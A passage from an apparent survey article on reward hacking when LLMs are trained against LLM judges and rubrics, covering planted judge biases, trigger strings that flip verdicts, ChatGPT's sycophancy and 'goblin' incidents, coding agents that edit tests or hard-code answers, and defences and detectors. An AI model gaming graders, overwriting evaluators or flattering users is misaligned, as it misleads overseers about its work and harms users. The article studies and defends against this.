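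Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to work well in training. But a judge that imitates this reasoning may also pick up the gold judge's blind spots, in which case a high gold score partly reflects shared errors. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the team's own reading was the only check that didn't rely on LLM judges.

The reasoning judges also required a lot of compute. 32 GPUs were reserved for the judge, in addition to the 32 that trained the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. Even with this much compute, a developer who looked only at the gold score would have chosen a policy that refuses to write an essay.

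### Biases planted in a judge

In these experiments the policy found its own exploit, which makes it hard to say why it found that one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. One judge scored each response against a rubric. Another checked for a single feature, and the reward was

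$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the response itself, and a particular format. Because the team recorded the two parts separately, it could see when the policy began to earn its reward from the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The table also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. The last column shows the trained policy's score on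 IFBench, a test of instruction following, or on HealthBench.

| Training task | Planted bias | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
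| Health | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Two of the eight combinations, blessings in instruction following and the format on health questions, never led to hacking. The team suspects the policy rarely produced these features, which would fit the earlier finding that exposure predicts which exploit a policy adopts first.

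Within each task, features that correlated with failure took longer to catch on. This makes sense if ordinary progress on the task spreads the features of good responses and holds back those of bad ones. But there are only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency could explain part of the pattern. The format's onset is also uncertain, since other reasonable thresholds put it as late as step 443.

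In both tasks, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, leaving the policy with lower scores than the 31.7 and 42.8 it had before training. The arithmetic experiments with trigger words showed a similar pattern, and the worst outcome came from a word that replaced the work. A run that looks fine after 400 steps can therefore still develop the more harmful kind of hacking.

A general benchmark could have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style earned higher scores from the benchmark's own LLM judge.

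Planted biases are simpler than natural ones. A fixed bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is large and consistent, whereas a real judge's preference for, say, confident writing is probably weaker and mixed with other preferences. The rubric judge that provided the "clean" score was an ordinary LLM with its own biases, so the experiment measures only the error added by the planted bias, not the total error.

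### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric grader can go wrong in two places. If $\hat r$ is the reward the judge gives, $r_{\text{rubric}}$ the reward from applying every criterion correctly, and $r^*$ the true reward, then

$$\hat r - r^* = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_{\text{rubric}})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{rubric}} - r^*)}_{\text{rubric error}}$$

With the earlier rubric for a parent's question about a feverish child, the judge makes an error if it credits a response that says only "use a thermometer" with explaining how to take a temperature. The error is in the rubric if a response recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and no criterion mentions doses. The judge can then get every verdict right and still give full marks, so a better judge won't fix the problem.

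#### Judge error under a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a team at the data company Scale AI, measured the two errors separately. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

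Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same course as the one with 7 billion.

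These shares are much higher than GPT-4o-mini's overall error rate because they cover only new credits. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, a growing share of its further gains can come from the judge's mistakes. A credit that disappears at one checkpoint and returns at a later one also counts as new again, so some of the initial 39% may be noise. The rise in these shares is therefore better evidence of hacking than their level. HealthBench supports this reading, since the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

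Of 53,447 wrongly given credits, 36.0% were for criteria that asked for several things when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These errors are all less blatant than accepting a lone symbol. The weak judge made about seven times as many of them as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more responses of the kind judges misread, without finding any special trick.

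Some criteria are hard for any judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Rubric error that a strong judge left in place

The Scale AI team then asked the panel to compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

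On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90.2% of their weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the rest.

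Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Training on a list of such facts rewards a policy for mentioning more things but does little to reward checking them. The trained responses became much longer and contained more false claims, although a longer response will contain more false claims even if the proportion stays the same.

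The choice of judge still affected how much overall quality fell. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Better verdicts therefore removed more than half of the decline in each field, and the rubric is the most likely source of the rest.

The judges without a rubric are also LLMs, so their preferences aren't the true reward. But LLM judges are better known for favoring long answers than short ones, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter responses. The improvement on HealthBench isn't conclusive either, because 76.1% of its rubric weight also rewards what a response contains. A stronger reservation is that the team ran each setup only once and didn't train a policy on rewritten rubrics, so it hasn't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

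An incomplete rubric isn't always so harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which omitting criteria lowered scores gradually, while reversing criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Omissions probably do the most harm when the easiest way to satisfy the remaining criteria makes the missing qualities worse, as padding a medical answer does.

If the training judge and a stronger judge use the same rubric, comparing them can't reveal that a policy is getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. That share would be zero for a policy that actually met every criterion but got worse in every other respect.

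### Two cases from ChatGPT

Developers rarely publish what went wrong with a reward in a deployed system, but OpenAI has done so twice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and went along with them in worse ways, which OpenAI lists as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and the next day began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

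Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI writes that "user feedback in particular can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each thumbs-up may have been sincere, but people's approval of a response in the moment differs systematically from what is good for them.

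The checks before release had much the same bias. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that a reward can fail this way in a major product and that a test based on user approval may not catch it. It doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Its account includes no reward weights, no sycophancy rates from before and after the update, and no comparison with a version trained without the new signal.

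The other case is more trivial, but OpenAI measured it better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. These mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

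The company compared responses to the same tasks with and without these creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with the words higher. No individual score looks like an error, since the reward was meant to encourage more or less this kind of playful metaphor. But the model could use the same metaphor on almost any topic.

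The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. OpenAI thinks the habit then spread further because the company reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, and it found many that mentioned creatures in the data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

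This is good evidence that a small stylistic preference in one reward can affect a whole product. It is weaker evidence about how the habit spread, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the creatures disappeared. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4, but it also removed the instructions asking for playful language. The case doesn't show any loss of quality either. A habit such as agreeing too readily would be harder to count than the goblins were once somebody noticed them, because it has no single word to search for.

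## What reduces false positives and hacking

OpenAI removed the reward behind its models' references to goblins only after it had released models trained on it. Developers can act earlier by checking a judge before training, teaching it to reject known tricks, adding a second judge, or correcting the grader while the policy learns. Many of these remedies do well on fixed sets of answers, but that is weak evidence that they work during training. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that test a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

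### Before training

An audit has to cover the policy as well as the judge, because the danger of a pattern depends on its exposure, which is the number of rewarded responses per step that would contain it at the start of training. Measuring exposure takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of questions, about 5% of what one of their training runs generates.

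Their results also suggest an exposure threshold for accepting a judge. In the runs with their four main judges, the policy never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. They then applied this threshold to nine runs with three other judges. In eight of them, it correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit any pattern. In the ninth, it predicted exploitation that did not occur.

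A score slightly better than exposure multiplies a pattern's share of the starting policy's responses by the average advantage the pattern would earn. That advantage accounts for how often the judge accepts ordinary responses. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, this score ranked the exploited one higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, mostly because it flags fewer patterns on easy questions.

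Replacing a judge that failed the audit worked better than blocking the worst pattern by rule, which delayed hacking only briefly. Policies trained with xVerify, the small verifier that accepted almost none of the patterns, exploited nothing in six runs, even though they started from the same checkpoints that went on to hack other judges.

A clean audit can still miss a rare pattern. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate could be as high as about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. With 256 responses per step, that caps its exposure at about 0.2, well under the pass mark. With the 8,192 responses per step that Huang's team used, the cap is about 6, so a large run needs a larger audit. (Nobody has shown that 1.92 is the right limit for large batches either.)

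Developers can also lower the risk of hacking by filtering the examples a policy learns from before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which policies first imitated another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six policies began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by their true reward, instead of the flawed grader's reward, removed the hacking learned from them.

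For code, fixing the tests may be cheaper. Zhang found that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Another project in the survey secured agents' environments, which cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. These figures come mostly from evaluating finished agents, so they don't show what exploits a policy would find over thousands of training steps.

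### Teaching the judge to reject known tricks

After a policy collapsed into outputting "Thought Process:", Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the judge by adding training examples. They took 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project, picked 20,000 of the questions, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new response to each. They kept only the first sentence of each response, which usually restates the task without answering it, and labelled all of these sentences as wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they called Master-RMs, on the combined 180,000 examples. The added sentences didn't include any of the ten empty responses used for testing.

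On a test set covering many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted essentially none of the ten empty responses, while the model it was trained from accepted them 9.0% of the time. Master-RM didn't become stricter with good answers, since its agreement with human graders was still high, with a kappa of 0.90.

The added sentences explain only part of the improvement. A model trained on the original 160,000 answers alone accepted just 0.1% of the empty responses on that test set. The difference is clearer on open-ended questions, where that model accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and the Master-RM 0.1%. The larger 32-billion-parameter Master-RM did worse on these questions, accepting a lone comma 5.1% of the time.

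According to Gupta and Joshi, the only tests of this method used fixed answers. No published run shows a Master-RM resisting exploitation by a policy trained against it.

#### A hardened judge inside a training run

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested their defence in training. They had found short strings that flip a judge's verdict from no to yes, and they used them to build 10,000 training examples for each judge. Half of the examples were correct answers. The other half were a mix of the strings alone, the strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the judge with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.

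They then trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 mathematics problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They ran ten random seeds with the original judge and ten with the hardened one. Each run produced 8,000 responses.

| Result on mathematics problems | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
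| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that ended in very short responses | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The means exaggerate the usual benefit because a few disastrous runs dominate the mean of 655, but the medians still fall by three quarters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one, so hardening prevented all eight collapses in the two experiments. Two runs with the hardened judge on the harder problems still ended with responses averaging under 30 words. The judge was no longer accepting many wrong answers in those runs, so something else had gone wrong in training.

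The protection also extended beyond the strings in the training data. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty responses, which the policies had found on their own. Across the two problem sets, the number of accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74.

It is less clear whether hardened judges would accept new triggers. Gupta and Joshi report that hardened judges still accepted newly discovered strings at rates of 8.75% to 31%, though the 31% was for Omni-Judge, which was not the judge in these training runs. When Li and colleagues repeated the search on the hardened Qwen3-30B using its own predictions, none of 807 candidates worked. That is encouraging, but a policy searches for much longer and isn't limited to strings the judge would predict.

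#### More triggers can make a judge worse

Fine-tuning Omni-Judge on trigger strings made it harder or easier to fool, depending on the strings chosen. Most of the strings collected for Omni-Judge fell into a few types, such as imitations of the formatting that separates speakers in a chat. Li and colleagues sorted them into nine types and measured the share of problems on which at least one unfamiliar string fooled the judge. This share was 30.4% before fine-tuning and fell to 4.0% after training on ten strings spread over all nine types. It rose to 98.2% after training on the ten strings that had flipped the judge most often, and to 99.9% after training on fifty strings, 41 of which came from only two types.

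A developer who collects every trick that fools the judge and trains it on the most successful ones could end up with a far weaker judge. The same experiment on a Qwen-based judge showed almost no such effect, and each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. Deploying a hardened judge without testing it on triggers from another source would still be reckless.

Cleaning the policy's response before the judge reads it takes less compute than retraining, but it works only for some judges. Leaving out every string with special symbols, role labels or words such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The original Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepts ordinary words as correct answers. It accepted "Okay," as the answer to 85% of the problems in the MATH set.

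A control experiment by the same team is the best argument against relying on fixed answers. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted the discovered strings on fewer than 4% of problems in each of the four test sets. When the team used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed through an exploit that no list of trigger strings would have included. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier made up an answer while grading and then approved it.

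### Using several judges

A developer can also combine several judges without changing any of them, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Researchers have long used such panels to evaluate finished models. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a panel of small judges outperformed a single large one. Training is a harder test, because the policy has thousands of steps in which to find whatever the panel misses.

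In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on medical questions with rubrics and then scored on the English part of HealthBench. Training on the average of two judges' ratings, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave a score of 0.307. Averaging diluted the better judge's ratings, so the score was clearly worse than with DeepSeek alone (0.338), though better than with Gemini alone (0.296).

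Their method, RaRE, changes the average in two ways. One is to give more weight to a confident judge. A judge that rates a response from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each rating, and the method uses these probabilities to calculate an average rating $E_j$ and a variance for judge $j$. The reward is then

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_j}$$

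Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another puts half on 1 and half on 5. The first has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

The other change is to drop responses when the judges disagree strongly about them. The method replaces the reward of such a response with the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, so its advantage in GRPO is zero and it has no effect on the update. Gemini and DeepSeek rated responses from 1 to 10, and a response was dropped if their ratings differed by at least three points.

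Dropping only about 5% of responses produced most of the visible gain, raising the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weighting alone, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.330, slightly below DeepSeek by itself. The best RaRE setting reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best of five single judges. Liu and colleagues report that combining dropping and confidence weighting works better than either one alone.

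On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the lead was 0.412 to 0.406, a difference of less than one question on the half of the test used. The HealthBench gain is larger, but its weakness is that GPT-4o-mini did the final grading and was also one of the training judges in some RaRE settings.

It is also unclear how much hacking RaRE prevents. A response that fools only one judge usually produces a large disagreement, so RaRE ignores that response. But if both judges accept a lone symbol, or both favor long answers, they agree and the policy is rewarded. Real judges share many errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods that try to correct for shared errors when combining verdicts have had mixed results and have not been tested in reinforcement learning.

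*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a grader for each question instead of averaging several. An agent running on GPT-5 either finds a suitable reward model online or writes a program to check the answer. The benefit is clearest where a general reward model fails badly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.5% on GSM8K before training, 11.3% after training on mixed tasks with one general reward model, and 73.6% after training with the agent's choices. But it scored only 42.4% after training with hand-picked graders, which used exact answer matching for mathematics. A correct matching rule should not lower accuracy, so something other than grading errors must explain part of these differences.

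### Penalties that hold the policy back

A KL penalty is the oldest of these defences and is already part of many training runs. In theory it offers real protection. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original proportions. If the policy starts out answering a question correctly 20% of the time and writing "{" 1% of the time, and the judge accepts both, "{" can never make up more than about 5% of its responses. If it gets the question right only 0.1% of the time, "{" can take over about 91%. The penalty protects the policy on questions it can already solve and does little on the hard ones, which is also where policies exploited their judges in practice.

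Real training doesn't reach this ideal policy. The small KL penalty in the "Thought Process:" run didn't prevent the collapse, even though a model of that size could surely solve many of the questions. This may be partly because a language model can't adjust its behavior on each question separately, so when an opener earns rewards on hard questions, the model starts using it on easy ones too.

A stronger KL penalty would keep the policy closer to its starting point, but it would also limit real improvement. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares the penalty's effect to stopping training early. The penalty probably delays reward hacking, but it can't replace a better grader.

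Penalizing a specific symptom can work better. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge increased the average response length from 1,610 characters to 3,869. With an explicit length penalty, the average was 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. At least some of that rise occurred because the test cut off long responses. Developers also need to know the symptom in advance, and penalizing length may lead to flattery or heavy formatting instead.

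### Bringing in a trusted grader now and then

If an accurate grader is too expensive to use at every step, a developer could use it at some of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this with its trigger words by alternating between the flawed grader and a perfect one. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, using the perfect grader every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger.

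These numbers make sense in terms of average reward. If the flawed grader always accepts "python" and the trusted one rejects the made-up outputs that come with it, using the trusted grader on every tenth step leaves the trigger with about 90% of its reward. Using it on every second step leaves 50%, and at that rate the policy didn't exploit "python" in the earlier experiment. The trigger may also have survived because the trusted grader rejects only wrong answers, not the word itself.

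Grading half of all steps with a trusted grader would take 38,400 scores in the example run from the discussion of costs, which has 300 steps and 256 responses per step. At the price that Plesner and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6, those scores would cost about $5,100. A person who spends two minutes on each response would need 1,280 hours.

#### Updating the grader

Trusted judgments are more useful if they also improve the cheap grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments. Each model was graded by a copy of itself. Claude Opus models stood in for human experts and gave written critiques and scores out of 100.

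Training directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores raised the stories' ratings by 39 points and the plans' by 18. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered and how many fewer expert judgments it needed.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions based on expert feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
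| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

In training with the graders without feedback, the expert's ratings began to fall within a few hundred steps. The team checked for this with the expert and kept the best checkpoint, so a developer without such checks would have got worse results than the top row shows.

In the story experiment, Ye and Benton rewrote the grader's instructions over four rounds, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first. After that, the grader was already scoring the policy's stories close to the maximum, and new instructions no longer helped it separate good stories from bad. Much of the expert budget went into detecting the decline and comparing sets of instructions. For research plans, the rewritten instructions did no better than the originals.

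Fine-tuning worked better because it changed the grader itself. At regular intervals, the team sampled fresh responses from the current policy, had the expert grade them, and trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. A grader trained only on the scores failed sooner. The team found no benefit in choosing unusually informative responses for the instructions, so a random sample may be good enough.

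The drawback of this design is that the same Opus model is used to train the grader and to measure success. If a policy found a kind of output that Opus scores too highly, the recovered share would rise, much as the refusal to write an essay received top scores from the gold judge. Training for too long on the expert's scores also made the policies' output repetitive, so the team had to choose where to stop. The 100% in the table is therefore the best result they could get from this expert before the output became repetitive, and it may be well short of what human experts would want.

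#### A critic that looks for the weakest claim

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer trusted checks by choosing which claims to check. A second language model, the critic, reads the policy's response and picks a claim that is likely to be false. An external tool checks only that claim. The policy earns a reward if the claim passes, the critic earns one if it fails, and both models keep training.

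The idea comes from treating a response as good only if it meets every criterion $c$, which means that its worst criterion decides the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, the critic picks criterion $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the response meets $c$. The critic learns to guess which criterion the response does worst on, because finding it directly would mean checking them all.

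In the main experiment, the policy wrote eight-sentence biographies and the tool checked claims against Wikipedia. Before training, Qwen3-8B made about 12 false claims in 34, so a random check would have found an error a third of the time. After training, about 3 claims in 27 were false and a random check would find an error only 11% of the time, so a critic that adapts becomes more valuable as errors get rarer.

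Wu and colleagues' method produced biographies in which 88.9% of claims were true, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim and 72.3% for training on ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model. Their method used 76,800 checks, while the exhaustive method used 438,949. Some of its small lead over the exhaustive method came from making fewer claims, as its biographies also contained slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1).

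The result depends on the tool. The critic earns a reward whenever the tool rejects a claim, so it can learn to pick true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, and the policy then learns to leave them out. The same tool also did the final scoring, so the scores would hide this problem. The paper also reports gains for code, where running a test can settle whether the code works. For tasks such as literary essays, nobody has a tool that can settle whether one sentence is good.

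### Detecting hacking

To detect hacking they failed to prevent, developers usually keep a second grader out of the reward and watch for a gap between the two graders' scores. Huang's team noticed this way that its policy was outputting "{". Training doesn't reward the policy for fooling the second grader, but the policy may still fool it by accident if the two graders share errors.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with LLM judges as ways to detect hacking. They gave already-trained coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the test files. They hid up to ten tests per problem from the agents. They also asked LLM judges to read each problem and the submitted code, then classify the code as a legitimate attempt, a shortcut, or a hack.

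Hidden tests produced errors in both directions. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, four legitimate solutions from three agents failed a hidden test, for example by missing an unusual case. Three programs from Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general. Some agents also wrote known answers into their code and still failed the visible tests, so a developer who inspected only passing programs would have missed these attempts.

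The LLM judges did better on these problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, and two older models made no mistakes. But the comparison included only 12 known hacks, and people reviewed only the 27 submissions that looked suspicious, so a hack that no detector flagged would not have counted as a miss. On nine problems whose tests accepted only one of several valid answers, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Gabor and colleagues consider most of these four errors debatable.

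Contest problems are short and have a definite right answer, which probably makes hacks easy to recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite a test with worse results, on artificial hacks by coding agents. Detectors scored a macro-F1 of 0.45, where 1 is perfect, and 0.63 when they could compare ten attempts side by side. On the hacks that the study classed as semantic, they scored between 0 and 0.4. However, an auditing agent flagged all six of the hacked runs in the experiment with planted judge biases, without seeing the judge. An agent that examines a whole run can notice a phrase becoming more common, which is impossible to see from a single response.

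Subtracting a detector's score from the reward makes the detector part of the grader, so the policy can learn to fool it too. Wu and Tang tried a version based on the policy's internal states instead of its text. They identified a direction in those states that corresponds to taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. The share of responses that overwrote the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The test covered only this one exploit.

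### How the remedies compare

"Fixed answers" in the table means that nobody trained a policy against the remedy in the experiment described.

| Remedy | Error tested | Setting | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing exposure | 14 known patterns, planted in the policy | Training, 1.5B policy | Predicted whether hacking would occur in 8 of 9 runs with new judges | Misses unknown patterns; doesn't repair the judge |
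| Master-RM | Ten empty responses | Fixed answers | Acceptance near zero, same agreement with people | No test in training |
| Hardening on discovered triggers | Triggers and empty responses | Training, 0.5B policy | Collapses fell from 8 of 20 runs to none | Two runs still ended in very short responses |
| RaRE | Disagreement between two judges | Training, 4B policy | 0.364 on HealthBench against 0.339 for the best single judge | Can't detect shared errors |
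| KL penalty | Empty openers; overoptimization | Training, several policies | Slows the policy's drift | Did not prevent collapse |
| Periodic trusted grading | Planted trigger words | Training, arithmetic | Prevents collapse if used every second step | Expensive; the trigger persists |
| Fine-tuning the grader on expert feedback | Overoptimization of a weak grader | Training, two tasks | Full gain with 3 to 10 times fewer expert judgments | The expert is a model and also measures success |
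| RLAC | False claims in biographies | Training, 4B and 8B policies | 5.7 times fewer checks with slightly higher accuracy | Needs a reliable tool for checking claims |
| LLM judge as detector | Hard-coded answers, edited tests, shortcuts | Finished coding agents | No known misses by GPT-5 on clear problems | Only 12 true cases |
| Penalizing a shortcut direction | Overwriting the evaluator | Training, one exploit | Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | A quarter of responses still hack |

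## Whether an external grader is needed

The remedies so far keep an external grader and try to make it cheaper or harder to exploit. A developer could also train without one. The case for this rests on three claims: little of the information a grader provides carries over to questions outside the training set, its systematic errors do carry over, and the agreement among the policy's own answers, or its confidence in them, tracks correctness well enough to replace the grader.

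### What a policy learns from its grader

The best evidence on the first two claims comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which reports 814 runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In each run, the policy was trained with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three trivia sets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and tested on about 750 others. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader accepted the answer more than half the time.

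The graders included an answer key and five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. These judges received only the question and the answer being graded. Two other graders could draw on more knowledge. One was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and the other was a judge that also received the reference answer.

If training passes a grader's knowledge on to the policy, the policy should get better at choosing which new questions to answer. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with a simple rule applied to the untrained policy. Under this rule, the untrained policy samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least, exactly as often as the trained policy abstains. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points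 above it and those trained with the reference-reading judge 1.0 above, but both leads could be due to chance.

Training with these three graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. But policies that graded themselves, with no outside knowledge, also changed 0.8 and 1.1 answers per hundred in the two directions. Subtracting the corrections made under self-grading leaves about one corrected answer per hundred (0.4 to 1.2, depending on the grader) that came from the grader's knowledge.

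Mistaken approvals of single answers didn't carry over to new questions either. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy it trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the difference fell to 3 points on new questions. The policy had mostly memorized wrong answers to individual training questions.

Trivia may be close to the worst case for passing on knowledge, because knowing that Vienna was the capital of Austria-Hungary doesn't help anyone name the capital of Yugoslavia, whereas a method for solving one equation can be used on others. The experiment therefore probably understates what a knowledgeable grader can teach in mathematics or programming. Even with trivia, the form of an answer carried over. With one judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong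 were now marked right, although the check was sometimes too lenient.

### Twelve rejected answers

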